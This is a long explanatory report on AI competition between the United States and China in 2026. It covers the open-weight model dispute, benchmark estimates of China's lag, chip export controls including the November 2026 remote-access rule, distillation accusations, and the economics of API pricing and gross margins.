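Anthropic's decision not to sign the letter drew accusations of self-interest. The venture capitalist David Sacks wrote that the company wouldn't stop until it had "kneecap[ped] open source", and Bill Gurley, another investor, said that open weights compete with its business strategy. OpenAI signed the letter but has faced the same suspicion. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, both companies had been warning American policymakers about powerful Chinese open models while those models were undercutting them on price and both companies were preparing to go public. Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, says the timing of the industry's calls for a slower pace is "very suspicious".

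Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on July 27 in a post published by the company. He said that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He wrote that a ban on legitimate American businesses would protect Anthropic from competition but probably wouldn't affect criminals. It also wouldn't address his greatest fear, that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI. The most dangerous model, he said, might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army.

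He asks instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. This answers the charge that Anthropic wants a ban, but the conflict of interest remains. The first two measures would hold back Anthropic's cheapest competitors. The tests would apply to Anthropic too, but they might be harder for open models to pass because users can remove the safeguards.

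A commercial motive doesn't make a warning false. Amodei has held these views for years, since before Chinese models threatened his sales. Anthropic has also accepted commercial losses over its principles. The Pentagon, for example, blacklisted the company after a dispute over using Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Loke herself thinks the companies have real safety concerns as well as commercial worries. The other side has commercial motives too, since Nvidia sells more chips if open models spread and many of the signatories save money by using them.

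Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, accepts that many people in the industry sincerely hold these views about safety, but he doesn't want the companies to form a "safety cartel" that decides which risks are acceptable and who may compete. He prefers rules made by governments, such as the European Union's requirement that developers of the most powerful models test them and report serious incidents.

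Amodei and the letter's signatories disagree about whether wide access to powerful models helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories think it does, because more people can find and fix flaws. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more, especially in biology, where an attacker might make a virus quickly but a defense could take years. Both sides favor testing, but the signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before release, because nobody can recall an open model's weights after a harm has been demonstrated.

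## How far behind China is, and what keeps it there

Most estimates published in 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. This gap matters to both sides of the argument about racing because it limits how long the United States could pause for testing before China caught up. Chinese laboratories have stayed that close partly by renting computing power abroad and, if American companies are right, by copying answers from American models. Both became harder to do in late 2026, so the gap may soon grow.

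### Turning scores into months

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models. At that rate, a model that scores 7 points below the best is about six months behind.

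Another way to measure the lag is to find when an American model first reached a Chinese model's score. DeepSeek-V3.2, released on December 1, 2025, scored 144.6. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached that level on March 31, eight months earlier. The best American model in early December, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 154.0, and that 9.4-point gap also converts to eight months.

The two methods rarely agree this closely, and neither is precise for a single model. Epoch AI's confidence interval for DeepSeek-V3.2 runs from 141.0 to 147.2, which equals about five months of progress. The lag also shrinks when a Chinese laboratory releases a strong model, then grows until the next one. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that the lag had averaged seven months since 2023 and ranged from four to 14 months.

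In May, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of only four months, or 8 points, since January. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gain would take nearly seven months. The two measures of the lag probably disagree because the frontier rises in jumps. Suppose a closed model scores 150 in January and an open one matches it in May. If a closed laboratory releases a model that scores 158 the same week, the open model is 8 points behind, even though it took only four months to match the January model.

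Point gaps from different editions of the index aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 were around 7 points apart in an earlier edition from Epoch AI, but about 3 apart in later tables.

### How tests can flatter a model

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and a laboratory can raise a model's score without making the model much more useful. Test questions may leak into the training data, or the laboratory may train the model on very similar problems. It can also choose which results to publish.

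The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing center, checked for this when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, the model looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. But CAISI (2026) found that on its own set of benchmarks, which included non-public tests, the model performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

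| Benchmark | What it tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 97% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 90% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research-level science | 74% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software repairs | 74% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench (non-public) | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 78% |
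| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 71% |

Tuning may not explain all of this pattern. When two models score above 90 percent, the test is too easy to separate them, so harder tests will show wider gaps even without tuning. But DeepSeek also stayed close on SWE-Bench Verified and FrontierScience, which left plenty of room for a wider gap.

CAISI combines the results with a method from school testing. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. A model's chance of solving a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability matches difficulty. CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks on which DeepSeek has a 50 percent chance.

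The result depends on the choice of subjects. CAISI gives equal weight to five fields, two of which, hacking and abstract reasoning, have only one benchmark each. DeepSeek did worst on those two benchmarks and PortBench, and these three of the nine benchmarks carry about half the total weight. Someone who cared mostly about mathematics would find a much smaller lag. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which makes deliberate bias less likely.

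The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* questions CAISI's claim that the gap is widening, since the Artificial Analysis index showed a fairly steady gap. It adds that CAISI, as a government center, probably has a political agenda. That is a reason to look for other evidence, though CAISI published its scores and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to check that it was running the model properly.

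Public rankings leave out models that laboratories have not released to the public, so they may understate the American lead. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations. Chinese laboratories may also have unreleased models.

### The estimates compared

Moonshot's Kimi models show how quickly the gap between Chinese and American models can change. In November 2025 CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, but still behind the leading American ones. Kimi K3 did so well on Arena in July 2026 that Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). It also ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), because several American companies had released new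 models.

K3 was also much weaker at hacking than at the tasks that impressed people on Arena. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a test based on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never gained full control of the target, but the best models did so in 20 cases on average. The two institutes called the results preliminary and did not say how many months behind K3 was.

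Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives two later estimates for particular skills. Open models trailed closed ones by about seven months at judging photos of IKEA furniture assembly, and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind at cyber tasks. NDTV reported that the UK institute found Chinese open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

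| Date | What it compares | Method | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Chinese and American models since 2023 | General index | 7 months on average | Epoch AI |
| May 1, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | Nine benchmarks, two of them held out | About 8 months | CAISI |
| May 29, 2026 | Open and closed models since January 2026 | General index | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
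| July 23, 2026 | Kimi K3 and leading American models | Hacking tests | Well behind, no figure in months | UK AISI and CAISI |
| September 23, 2026 | Open and closed models | Photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 16, 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models | Cyber index | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

The four-month figure is the smallest, but it describes open models from any country and covers less than half a year. The seven-month average goes back to 2023 and includes the period when the lag reached 14 months. CAISI's eight-month figure is for one model, measured partly on tests its developer couldn't prepare for. China is probably about half a year behind in general and somewhat further behind in hacking and unfamiliar problems.

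Some measures of the gap can't be converted into months. Bloomberg Intelligence found that the performance gap shrank from 9 percent in May to a record low of 6 percent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). A 6 percent gap could take weeks or years to close, depending on how hard the remaining tasks are.

By late November the gap on the Artificial Analysis index looked much wider. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 points against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method and added a test of how often models make things up, on which Chinese models did slightly worse. But American models had also improved, and Tom's Hardware suggested the lag could grow to nine months.

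### Chips and memory

The United States has more AI computing power than China mainly because its companies can buy the best chips. Since 2019 the American and Dutch governments have kept the Dutch company ASML from selling its most advanced chipmaking machines to China. The Commerce Department added broad controls on AI chip exports to China in October 2022, and in December 2024 the United States also banned sales of the very fast memory these chips need.

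The policy has changed direction. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that would also have covered some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In January 2026 the Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, but Beijing told Chinese companies to hold off on buying it.

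80,000 Hours, a careers organization, gives the fullest set of estimates in a late 2026 podcast script:

- The United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China.
- It produces about 50 times as much each year. This presumably counts American chips made in Taiwan.
- Huawei could put Chinese-made memory in only about 16 percent of its 2026 AI chips. The rest depended on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.
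- American chips will supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027.

The script's presenter thinks AI development may need to slow down, and these figures help her case because they suggest that China couldn't easily catch up during a pause. The figures are roughly consistent with each other, though. If China has a sixteenth of American capacity and makes a third of that itself, its domestically made capacity is about one forty-eighth of the American total.

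Chinese companies have found several ways around the controls. In 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, which gamers and designers normally use and fall just below the export limits. Smugglers relabeled better chips with an invented brand, and one network moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips. After Malaysia, under American pressure, began requiring export permits, China's imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent.

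But 80,000 Hours says the largest channel was renting chips, which was legal. Tencent made a deal to rent chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance used a cluster in Norway. Most of the rented capacity was in Southeast Asia. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers. They carried the training data in suitcases full of hard drives, because sending it over the internet could have taken months, and planned to fly home with the finished model.

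### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, had said that renting out computing power did not count as an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the new rule a significant change of policy. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

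The rule took effect on November 19. Suppliers need a license to provide advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the usual eight chips per server, the engineers in Malaysia would have been at more than three times the limit.

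Linked data centers count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work across several buildings. Chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licenses too, unless they are for American companies. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until February 17, 2027, to get permission.

One weak point is the rule's exemption for the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. Those systems can run on the same kinds of chips as language models, so an inspector would have to know what each chip was doing. The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS had earlier supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation, and WilmerHale notes that BIS seems to claim that power in the rule anyway.

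Early reports suggest that the rule could badly hurt some laboratories. Moonshot trains its models mostly on rented foreign machines. If it lost them all, the time between major releases could grow from six months to a year or more, and Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027, according to Reuters' sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot has been looking for more capacity in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors.

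Slower releases could increase how far Chinese models lag on average, even if each new model started just as close to the frontier. Suppose a Chinese laboratory's new model starts four months behind and the laboratory releases nothing better for six months. Its lag grows from four months to ten and averages seven. If the next model takes a year, the lag reaches 16 months and averages ten. Other Chinese laboratories release models in between, so the country's overall lag would increase by less unless they were all delayed.

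### Distillation and the accusations

Chinese laboratories may also have saved computing power by learning from American models. To distill a model, a developer sends it many questions, records the answers along with any available reasoning, and trains its own model to produce similar text. This takes much less computing power than having the new model find good solutions by trial and error, because the stronger model's answers already supply them. The new model mostly learns what the questions cover, and the developer still needs a capable base model to start from.

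The dispute over distillation is about developers distilling a competitor's model without permission. Developers often distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and nobody objects to that. Anthropic made its first accusation in February 2026, and the White House followed in April. By September, Anthropic's count of suspicious exchanges had risen from 16 million to nearly 200 million. It attributed them to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, and linked more than 151 million to Alibaba. The increase may reflect more copying, better detection by Anthropic, or both.

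OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and it linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). On September 8, three American agencies, including the FBI, accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation.

Moonshot denied that distillation explained K3's performance. It told a Chinese newspaper in July that the gains came from changes to the model's architecture, the way its parts fit together. Several other leading Chinese laboratories also deny that their progress comes from copying.

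Moonshot's reply doesn't rule out copying, because a laboratory can improve its architecture and also copy answers from other models. The accusations are inconclusive too, since they come mostly from competitors, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how many a laboratory used in training or how much they helped. The delay of Zhipu's GLM-5.5 is better evidence. Zhipu had planned to release the model in November, and a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that American safeguards against distillation were partly responsible for the delay. The source was anonymous, but if the account is accurate, Zhipu was probably depending on answers from American models.

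The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might also help explain why K3 was so much better at coding than at hacking. Public versions of American models have safeguards against dangerous cyber requests, so anyone copying their answers would get fewer about hacking.

### How much of the catch-up copying explains

80,000 Hours reports that Chinese models are six and a half months behind, half the lag of about 13 months that it would expect from computing power alone. It also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that distillation closes about half the gap and helps as much as having four times as many chips.

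These numbers are consistent if each doubling of the difference in computing power adds the same amount to the lag. A sixteenfold difference is four doublings, so a 13-month lag would mean about three and a quarter months per doubling. Quadrupling China's chips would remove two doublings and cut the lag to six and a half months.

That is probably an upper limit, because it doesn't allow for other explanations. Chinese laboratories have good researchers and efficient designs, and they can learn from published American research. Some of their apparent progress may come from tuning models to benchmarks. DeepSeek also matched OpenAI's o1 within four months, even though OpenAI had kept its methods secret. Distillation could still account for several months of the catch-up, but the evidence doesn't support a precise figure.

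Even if all copying stopped, China would not immediately fall 13 months behind. Chinese laboratories would keep the models they had already trained, so the lag could grow by at most one month each month.

Kyle Chan told VOA that the effects will come in stages. Efforts to stop distillation affect post-training, the stage that refines an existing model for particular tasks, so they can slow minor releases soon. Limits on rented chips affect pretraining, which builds a model's basic abilities and takes far more computing power, so they will mainly affect the next generation of flagship models.

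### Whether chip controls protect the lead

Supporters of export controls can point to Moonshot, which expects long delays if it loses its rented chips and doesn't think Chinese capacity could replace them. Chinese chips are also far behind Nvidia's. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 million billion low-precision calculations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 can do between 35 and 50 million billion. The Nvidia chip also has twice the memory and moves data about five times as fast. China could compensate for weaker chips by using more of them, but it would need a great many, and memory is already scarce.

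Critics reply that chip shortages push China to learn to do without American technology. DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's system to Huawei's. Zhipu released GLM-5.4 in late November with 750 billion parameters and says that a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. If that claim holds up, the chip shortage will have held Zhipu back less than Washington hoped.

Efficient methods don't make up for a shortage of chips, though, because American laboratories can adopt those methods once Chinese ones publish them, and then apply them on many more chips. The argument about Chinese chipmaking is stronger, because a factory that can sell everything it makes has money to improve. But China was already trying to become self-sufficient, and it discouraged purchases of the H200 even when Washington allowed them. Selling more American chips to China probably wouldn't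 have made Beijing give up on its own industry, though it might have given Chinese companies less reason to buy from domestic chipmakers.

Controls can also reduce American companies' sales. 80,000 Hours argues that the companies lose little, because other customers are waiting to buy any chips that can't be sold to China. That may be true over a few years, but Bloomberg reported in November that data centers in Asia had spare capacity after the new rule.

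Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, expects the effects to differ between laboratories. Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centers, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. He calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. If they can, the controls will have given the United States a few extra years at most; otherwise, the lag should start to grow with the next generation of flagship models.

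## Why prices fell, and why some rose again

Using an AI model of a given ability costs far less than it did two years ago, mainly because developers have learned to run models with less computing power. Competition pushed prices down further, and by summer 2026 American and Chinese companies were undercutting each other. In August, DeepSeek, the company best known for low prices, more than quadrupled some of its prices, apparently because its chips couldn't serve all its customers at busy times.

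### DeepSeek's early cuts and the R1 cost figure

DeepSeek started its first price war in May 2024, when it charged 1 yuan ($0.14) per million input tokens and 2 yuan ($0.28) per million output tokens for its V2 model. Within weeks Alibaba had cut the price of one model by 97 percent, and Baidu had made two of its models free. The investor Tunguz writes in *White Label AI* that Chinese API prices fell by 90 percent that year. Few Americans used Chinese models then, so the Chinese companies were competing with each other.

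Americans noticed DeepSeek's low prices in January 2025, when the company released R1, a reasoning model, at $2.19 per million output tokens. OpenAI charged $60 for o1, which R1 roughly matched in performance. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, partly because of widespread reports that R1 had cost less than $6 million to train.

That figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model that R1 was built on. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. This covered only V3's final training run. DeepSeek acknowledged in the report that it left out earlier research and experiments. It also left out salaries and the extra training that turned V3 into R1, whose cost DeepSeek later put at $294,000. The figure is therefore not comparable with another laboratory's whole budget. The final run was still unusually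 cheap, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute.

A low training cost doesn't explain a low price per token, though. A developer pays for training once, however many tokens it sells, but pays for inference every time someone uses the model.

### The price war of 2026

DeepSeek released V4 in late April 2026 in two sizes. At launch, the smaller V4 Flash cost $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens, while V4 Pro cost $1.74 and $3.48, according to Apidog's *DeepSeek V4 API pricing*. *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified* (Zieminski, 2026) reports that DeepSeek soon cut V4 Pro's price by 75 percent as a promotion, then made the cut permanent on May 22. ByteDance and Tencent had to follow, according to *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*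 (Jiang, 2026).

In July the cuts spread to American companies. On July 30, two weeks after Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model for bulk work, by 80 percent. The price per million tokens fell from $1 to $0.20 for input and from $6 to $1.20 for output, according to *DeepSeek to Raise Prices as OpenAI Offers Latest Cut Amid Industry Shift* (Lv, 2026). Luna had been out for three weeks. A week after the cut, OpenAI gave free users unlimited text chats with it.

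Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* describes similar moves by other American companies that month. Google released three models designed for efficiency, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI sold Grok 4.5 at Luna's original price, and Meta priced Muse Spark 1.1 aggressively. Anthropic did not follow, and its Claude Opus 4.8 cost $25 per million output tokens, about 90 times V4 Flash's price of $0.28. V4 Flash did nearly as well as Opus 4.8 on difficult coding tests, but that doesn't mean it is as good at everything else.

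Even Anthropic made some of its best models cheaper. It advertised Claude Opus 5 as frontier intelligence at half the price of Fable 5, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026). By the end of September it was charging $20 per million output tokens for Opus 5.5, Global Times reports.

### DeepSeek's August increase

In June, DeepSeek told customers that it would double its prices during Beijing's working hours, but it didn't set a date. In August it announced a much larger increase, which took effect at midnight on August 17, Beijing time (DeepSeek, 2026). The table shows prices per million tokens, taken from copies of DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* page from before and after the change. "Cached" input is text that DeepSeek has recently processed and can reuse.

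| Model and period | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Flash, until August 16 | $0.14 | $0.0028 | $0.28 |
| V4 Flash, from August 17, off-peak | $0.22 | $0.007 | $0.66 |
| V4 Flash, from August 17, peak | $0.44 | $0.014 | $1.32 |
| V4 Pro, until August 16 | $0.435 | $0.0036 | $0.87 |
| V4 Pro, from August 17, off-peak | $0.66 | $0.022 | $1.98 |
| V4 Pro, from August 17, peak | $1.32 | $0.044 | $3.96 |

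For V4 Pro, the increase mostly undid the spring discount. Compared with the April list price, its new output price was 14 percent higher at peak hours and well below it off-peak. V4 Flash had never been discounted, so its users were paying more than at any time since its launch. The steepest rise was for cached input on V4 Pro, which cost 12 times as much at peak hours. That adds most to the cost of running AI agents, because they send the same text again and again.

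Whether customers pay the peak price also depends on their time zone. Peak hours are 9 a.m. to noon and 2 p.m. to 6 p.m. in Beijing, Monday to Friday. In New York in August, that is 9 p.m. to midnight and 2 a.m. to 6 a.m. An American company that used DeepSeek only in the daytime never paid the peak price, though the price it paid for output still more than doubled.

According to *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026), DeepSeek said it wanted "to allocate resources more reasonably". Charging double at busy times does this by encouraging customers to move work that can wait to the night. But DeepSeek raised its off-peak prices too, so spreading demand more evenly can't have been the only aim. The company was raising money and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Rai notes that its founder would have to consider investors' expectations for the first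 time.

Part of the increase lasted less than a month. On September 10 DeepSeek cut V4 Flash's prices again, according to *Пользоваться DeepSeek становится гораздо дешевле* (2026), a Russian news report. Cached input became 60 percent cheaper, new input 33 percent and output 11 percent, compared with the August yuan prices in TechNode's *DeepSeek to introduce peak and off-peak pricing for its API* (2026). In November DeepSeek also limited free users, who use chips but bring in no money.

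Other Chinese companies had raised prices before DeepSeek did. Lv reports an estimate that Zhipu raised its API prices by 83 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and that API use still grew by 400 percent. The cloud divisions of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu also raised some prices early in the year. Some Chinese prices were therefore rising while DeepSeek was starting a price war.

### One job at each price

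Suppose a company has a model read 1 million tokens of documents and write 100,000 tokens of summaries. In early July, Luna cost $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, so the job cost $1.60. The table shows the job's cost after each price change, without caching. DeepSeek announced its September prices in yuan, so those figures use the exchange rate implied by its August price lists. The Luna column uses OpenAI's July 30 price from the second row on.

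| Period (2026) | GPT-5.6 Luna | V4 Flash, off-peak | V4 Flash, peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early July | $1.60 | $0.17 | $0.17 |
| July 30 to August 16 | $0.32 | $0.17 | $0.17 |
| From August 17 | $0.32 | $0.29 | $0.57 |
| From September 10 | $0.32 | about $0.21 | about $0.41 |

In early July the American model cost more than nine times as much as the Chinese one, but by late August it was the cheaper of the two during Beijing's office hours. So Chinese models no longer always cost a small fraction of what their American competitors do, at least among small models that companies sell for bulk work. V4 Flash still costs far less than Anthropic's best models.

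The increase was larger with caching. If DeepSeek had already processed 900,000 of the million input tokens, the job on V4 Flash would have cost about 4 cents before August 17 and 19 cents at peak hours afterward. That is slightly more than a fourfold rise, compared with 3.4 times without caching.

### What makes a model cheap to run

The largest saving usually comes from using only part of the model. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain smaller networks called experts, and a component called a router picks a few of them for each token. V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion per token, according to *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, a page by Doubleword, a company that hosts the model. Each token therefore needs less than a twentieth of the calculations it would need if the model used every parameter. All 284 billion parameters still have to be in memory, because the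 next token may need different experts.

TechNode's *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals* (2026) estimates that some Chinese models use about 10 percent or less of their parameters for each token, compared with 15 to 30 percent for some American models. The American figure is largely guesswork, since the leading American labs don't publish their designs.

A model also needs memory for the text it is working on. For each token, every layer stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, which the model uses whenever it generates a new token. DeepSeek's V2 has 60 layers with 128 attention heads each, and each head would normally store 128 numbers for the key and 128 for the value. That is about 2 million numbers per token. At two bytes per number, a document of 100,000 tokens would take up 390 gigabytes, more than two Nvidia H200 chips can hold.

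V2 instead compresses the keys and values in each layer into 576 numbers and reconstructs what it needs from them. The same document then takes up about 7 gigabytes, so one chip can serve many more customers. DeepSeek went further in September 2025 with sparse attention, in which the model processes each new token using only the earlier tokens that seem most relevant. It cut its API prices by more than half at the same time, a fairly clear case of a better design leading to a lower price.

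Quantization, the low-precision format that Chinese laboratories use to save memory, also saves time. A chip often spends more time fetching parameters from memory than calculating with them. Storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the data the chip must fetch, and using 4 bits halves it again, though a model becomes less accurate if the precision is too low.

An AI agent that repairs software may send the same files to the model dozens of times, adding a little each time. With caching, the provider can keep the keys and values from earlier requests and process only the new text. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) measured token use and cost for coding agents at Kimi K3's list prices. At low reasoning effort, cached input made up 90 percent of the tokens but 27 percent of the cost. Output made up less than 4 percent of the tokens and more than half of the cost.

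Batching lets a chip fetch a model's parameters once and use them for many customers. Suppose fetching them takes 10 milliseconds. A chip serving one customer produces one token in that time, but it can produce 50 tokens for 50 customers in only slightly more time, until calculation becomes the bottleneck. Mixture-of-experts models need especially large batches. DeepSeek's V3 picks eight of 256 experts for each token, so a batch of 32 tokens gives each expert only one token on average. A company with a lot of traffic can therefore run such a model much more cheaply than a company with little.

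Good scheduling keeps the chips busy. TechNode estimates that leading Chinese providers use more than 70 percent of their chips' capacity, compared with 40 to 50 percent across the industry. Raising use from 45 to 70 percent would cut the chip cost per token by about a third. TechNode adds that Chinese companies pay less for electricity, but chips usually cost far more than the power they consume.

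Open weights let several companies compete to host the same model. Doubleword charged $0.18 per million output tokens for V4 Flash, or $0.09 if the customer could wait up to 24 hours, when DeepSeek charged $0.28. Waiting lets the host use chips that would otherwise be idle, and DeepSeek's off-peak discount works the same way. But Doubleword had little capacity for immediate answers, so the lowest price wasn't available to everyone. That helps explain how DeepSeek could later charge several times as much at peak hours without losing all its customers to other hosts.

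### Margins and selling below cost

A low price can come from low costs or from a company's willingness to lose money. The usual way to tell which is to look at the gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying to serve customers. A company with a positive gross margin can still lose money overall if training and research cost more than it earns on sales.

Lv claims that DeepSeek lost more money as customers used its models more. But according to later media reports cited by Global Times, DeepSeek's gross margin on its API was 82.9 percent in the first seven months of 2026, before the August price increase. If that is right, serving customers cost DeepSeek about 17 cents for every dollar they paid, even at its lowest prices.

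The figure may be unreliable. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, DeepSeek didn't comment on the reports, and a company looking for investors wants to appear profitable. The reports don't explain how DeepSeek counted the cost of its chips or its free chatbot. Cheap computing from the state could also raise the margin, and so could the older models DeepSeek was selling before late April.

DeepSeek had disclosed similar numbers in early 2025, when it said that it used an average of 1,814 Nvidia H800 chips over one day to serve all its customers. At $2 per chip per hour, that came to $87,072, according to Lee's *Are frontier labs making 80+% gross margins on LLM inference?* DeepSeek calculated that it would have earned $562,027 if it had sold every token at R1's price, which implies a margin of about 85 percent. DeepSeek said its real revenue was much lower because many people used the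 free chatbot or cheaper services.

Prices from other hosts are also useful, since a host that didn't develop the model has less reason to lose money on it. Doubleword's $0.18 suggests that $0.28 was enough to cover the cost of running V4 Flash. SiliconFlow's price for V4 Pro is little help in estimating what that model costs to run. SiliconFlow's *DeepSeek V4 API Pricing* lists it at $3.135 per million output tokens, which is more than three times DeepSeek's discounted $0.87 but almost exactly 10 percent below DeepSeek's launch price. SiliconFlow may simply have based its price on the launch price and never adjusted it.

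| Company | Period | Gross margin | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, API only | January to July 2026 | 82.9% | Media reports |
| MiniMax, API and business services | January to September 2025 | 69.4% | Company filings |
| MiniMax, whole company | January to September 2025 | 23.3% | Company filings |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 40% | Press report |

The MiniMax figures come from China Innovation Watch and the Anthropic figure from Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown*. MiniMax's filings are the strongest evidence, because a company can face legal penalties for misstating its accounts when it sells shares. They show that a Chinese company could earn a good margin on a low-priced API, while its other products, such as consumer apps, earned much less.

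American AI companies' margins may have improved since 2025. MBI Deep Dives' *AI Economics in the East* reports that Brad Gerstner mentioned rumors of 50 to 60 percent margins. His firm owns stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so he profits if investors believe him.

None of this makes the companies profitable. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, nearly as much as its revenue of $4.5 billion. Zhipu spent seven times its revenue on research in 2024. To cover all of this spending, the companies would need much higher prices or much larger sales. Sam Altman is counting on larger sales. According to Axios, he said OpenAI would have so much usage that it would not need to be "a gigantically high-margin business" to pay for training.

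The evidence suggests that investors, and in some cases the state, are paying for research that Chinese laboratories' sales don't yet cover. The same is true of American laboratories, which have much more private money. The evidence doesn't support the claim that Chinese laboratories sell tokens for less than they cost to produce.

### Why measures of the price disagree

DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million output tokens for V2 in May 2024 and the same price for V4 Flash two years later. But the price had fallen sharply relative to what the model could do, because V4 Flash can do work that no model could do at any price in 2024.

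*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compares the two approaches using 21,024 posted prices. Following the same models from month to month, Zhu finds that prices per token fell by only 7 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. This method misses most of the improvement because companies seldom cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price.

To allow for this, Zhu estimates each model's ability from 4,605 benchmark scores and fits the equation

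log p = α + βθ + δ

where p is a model's price per token, θ is its ability, β is how much more buyers pay for extra ability, and δ is a separate amount for each month. The constant α sets the general level of prices. Changes in δ show how the price of a fixed level of ability moves. By this measure prices fell by about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 59 percent.

The result depends on which benchmarks go into the measure of ability. Zhu found signs that six of the ten most important benchmarks might have leaked into training data. Removing them barely changed the ranking of the models, but it slowed the estimated fall in prices to about 29 percent a year, and the interval around that estimate included zero. All the decline came in 2025. Zhu's index didn't fall between January and July 2026, though that period ended before OpenAI's price cut to Luna could have had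 much effect.

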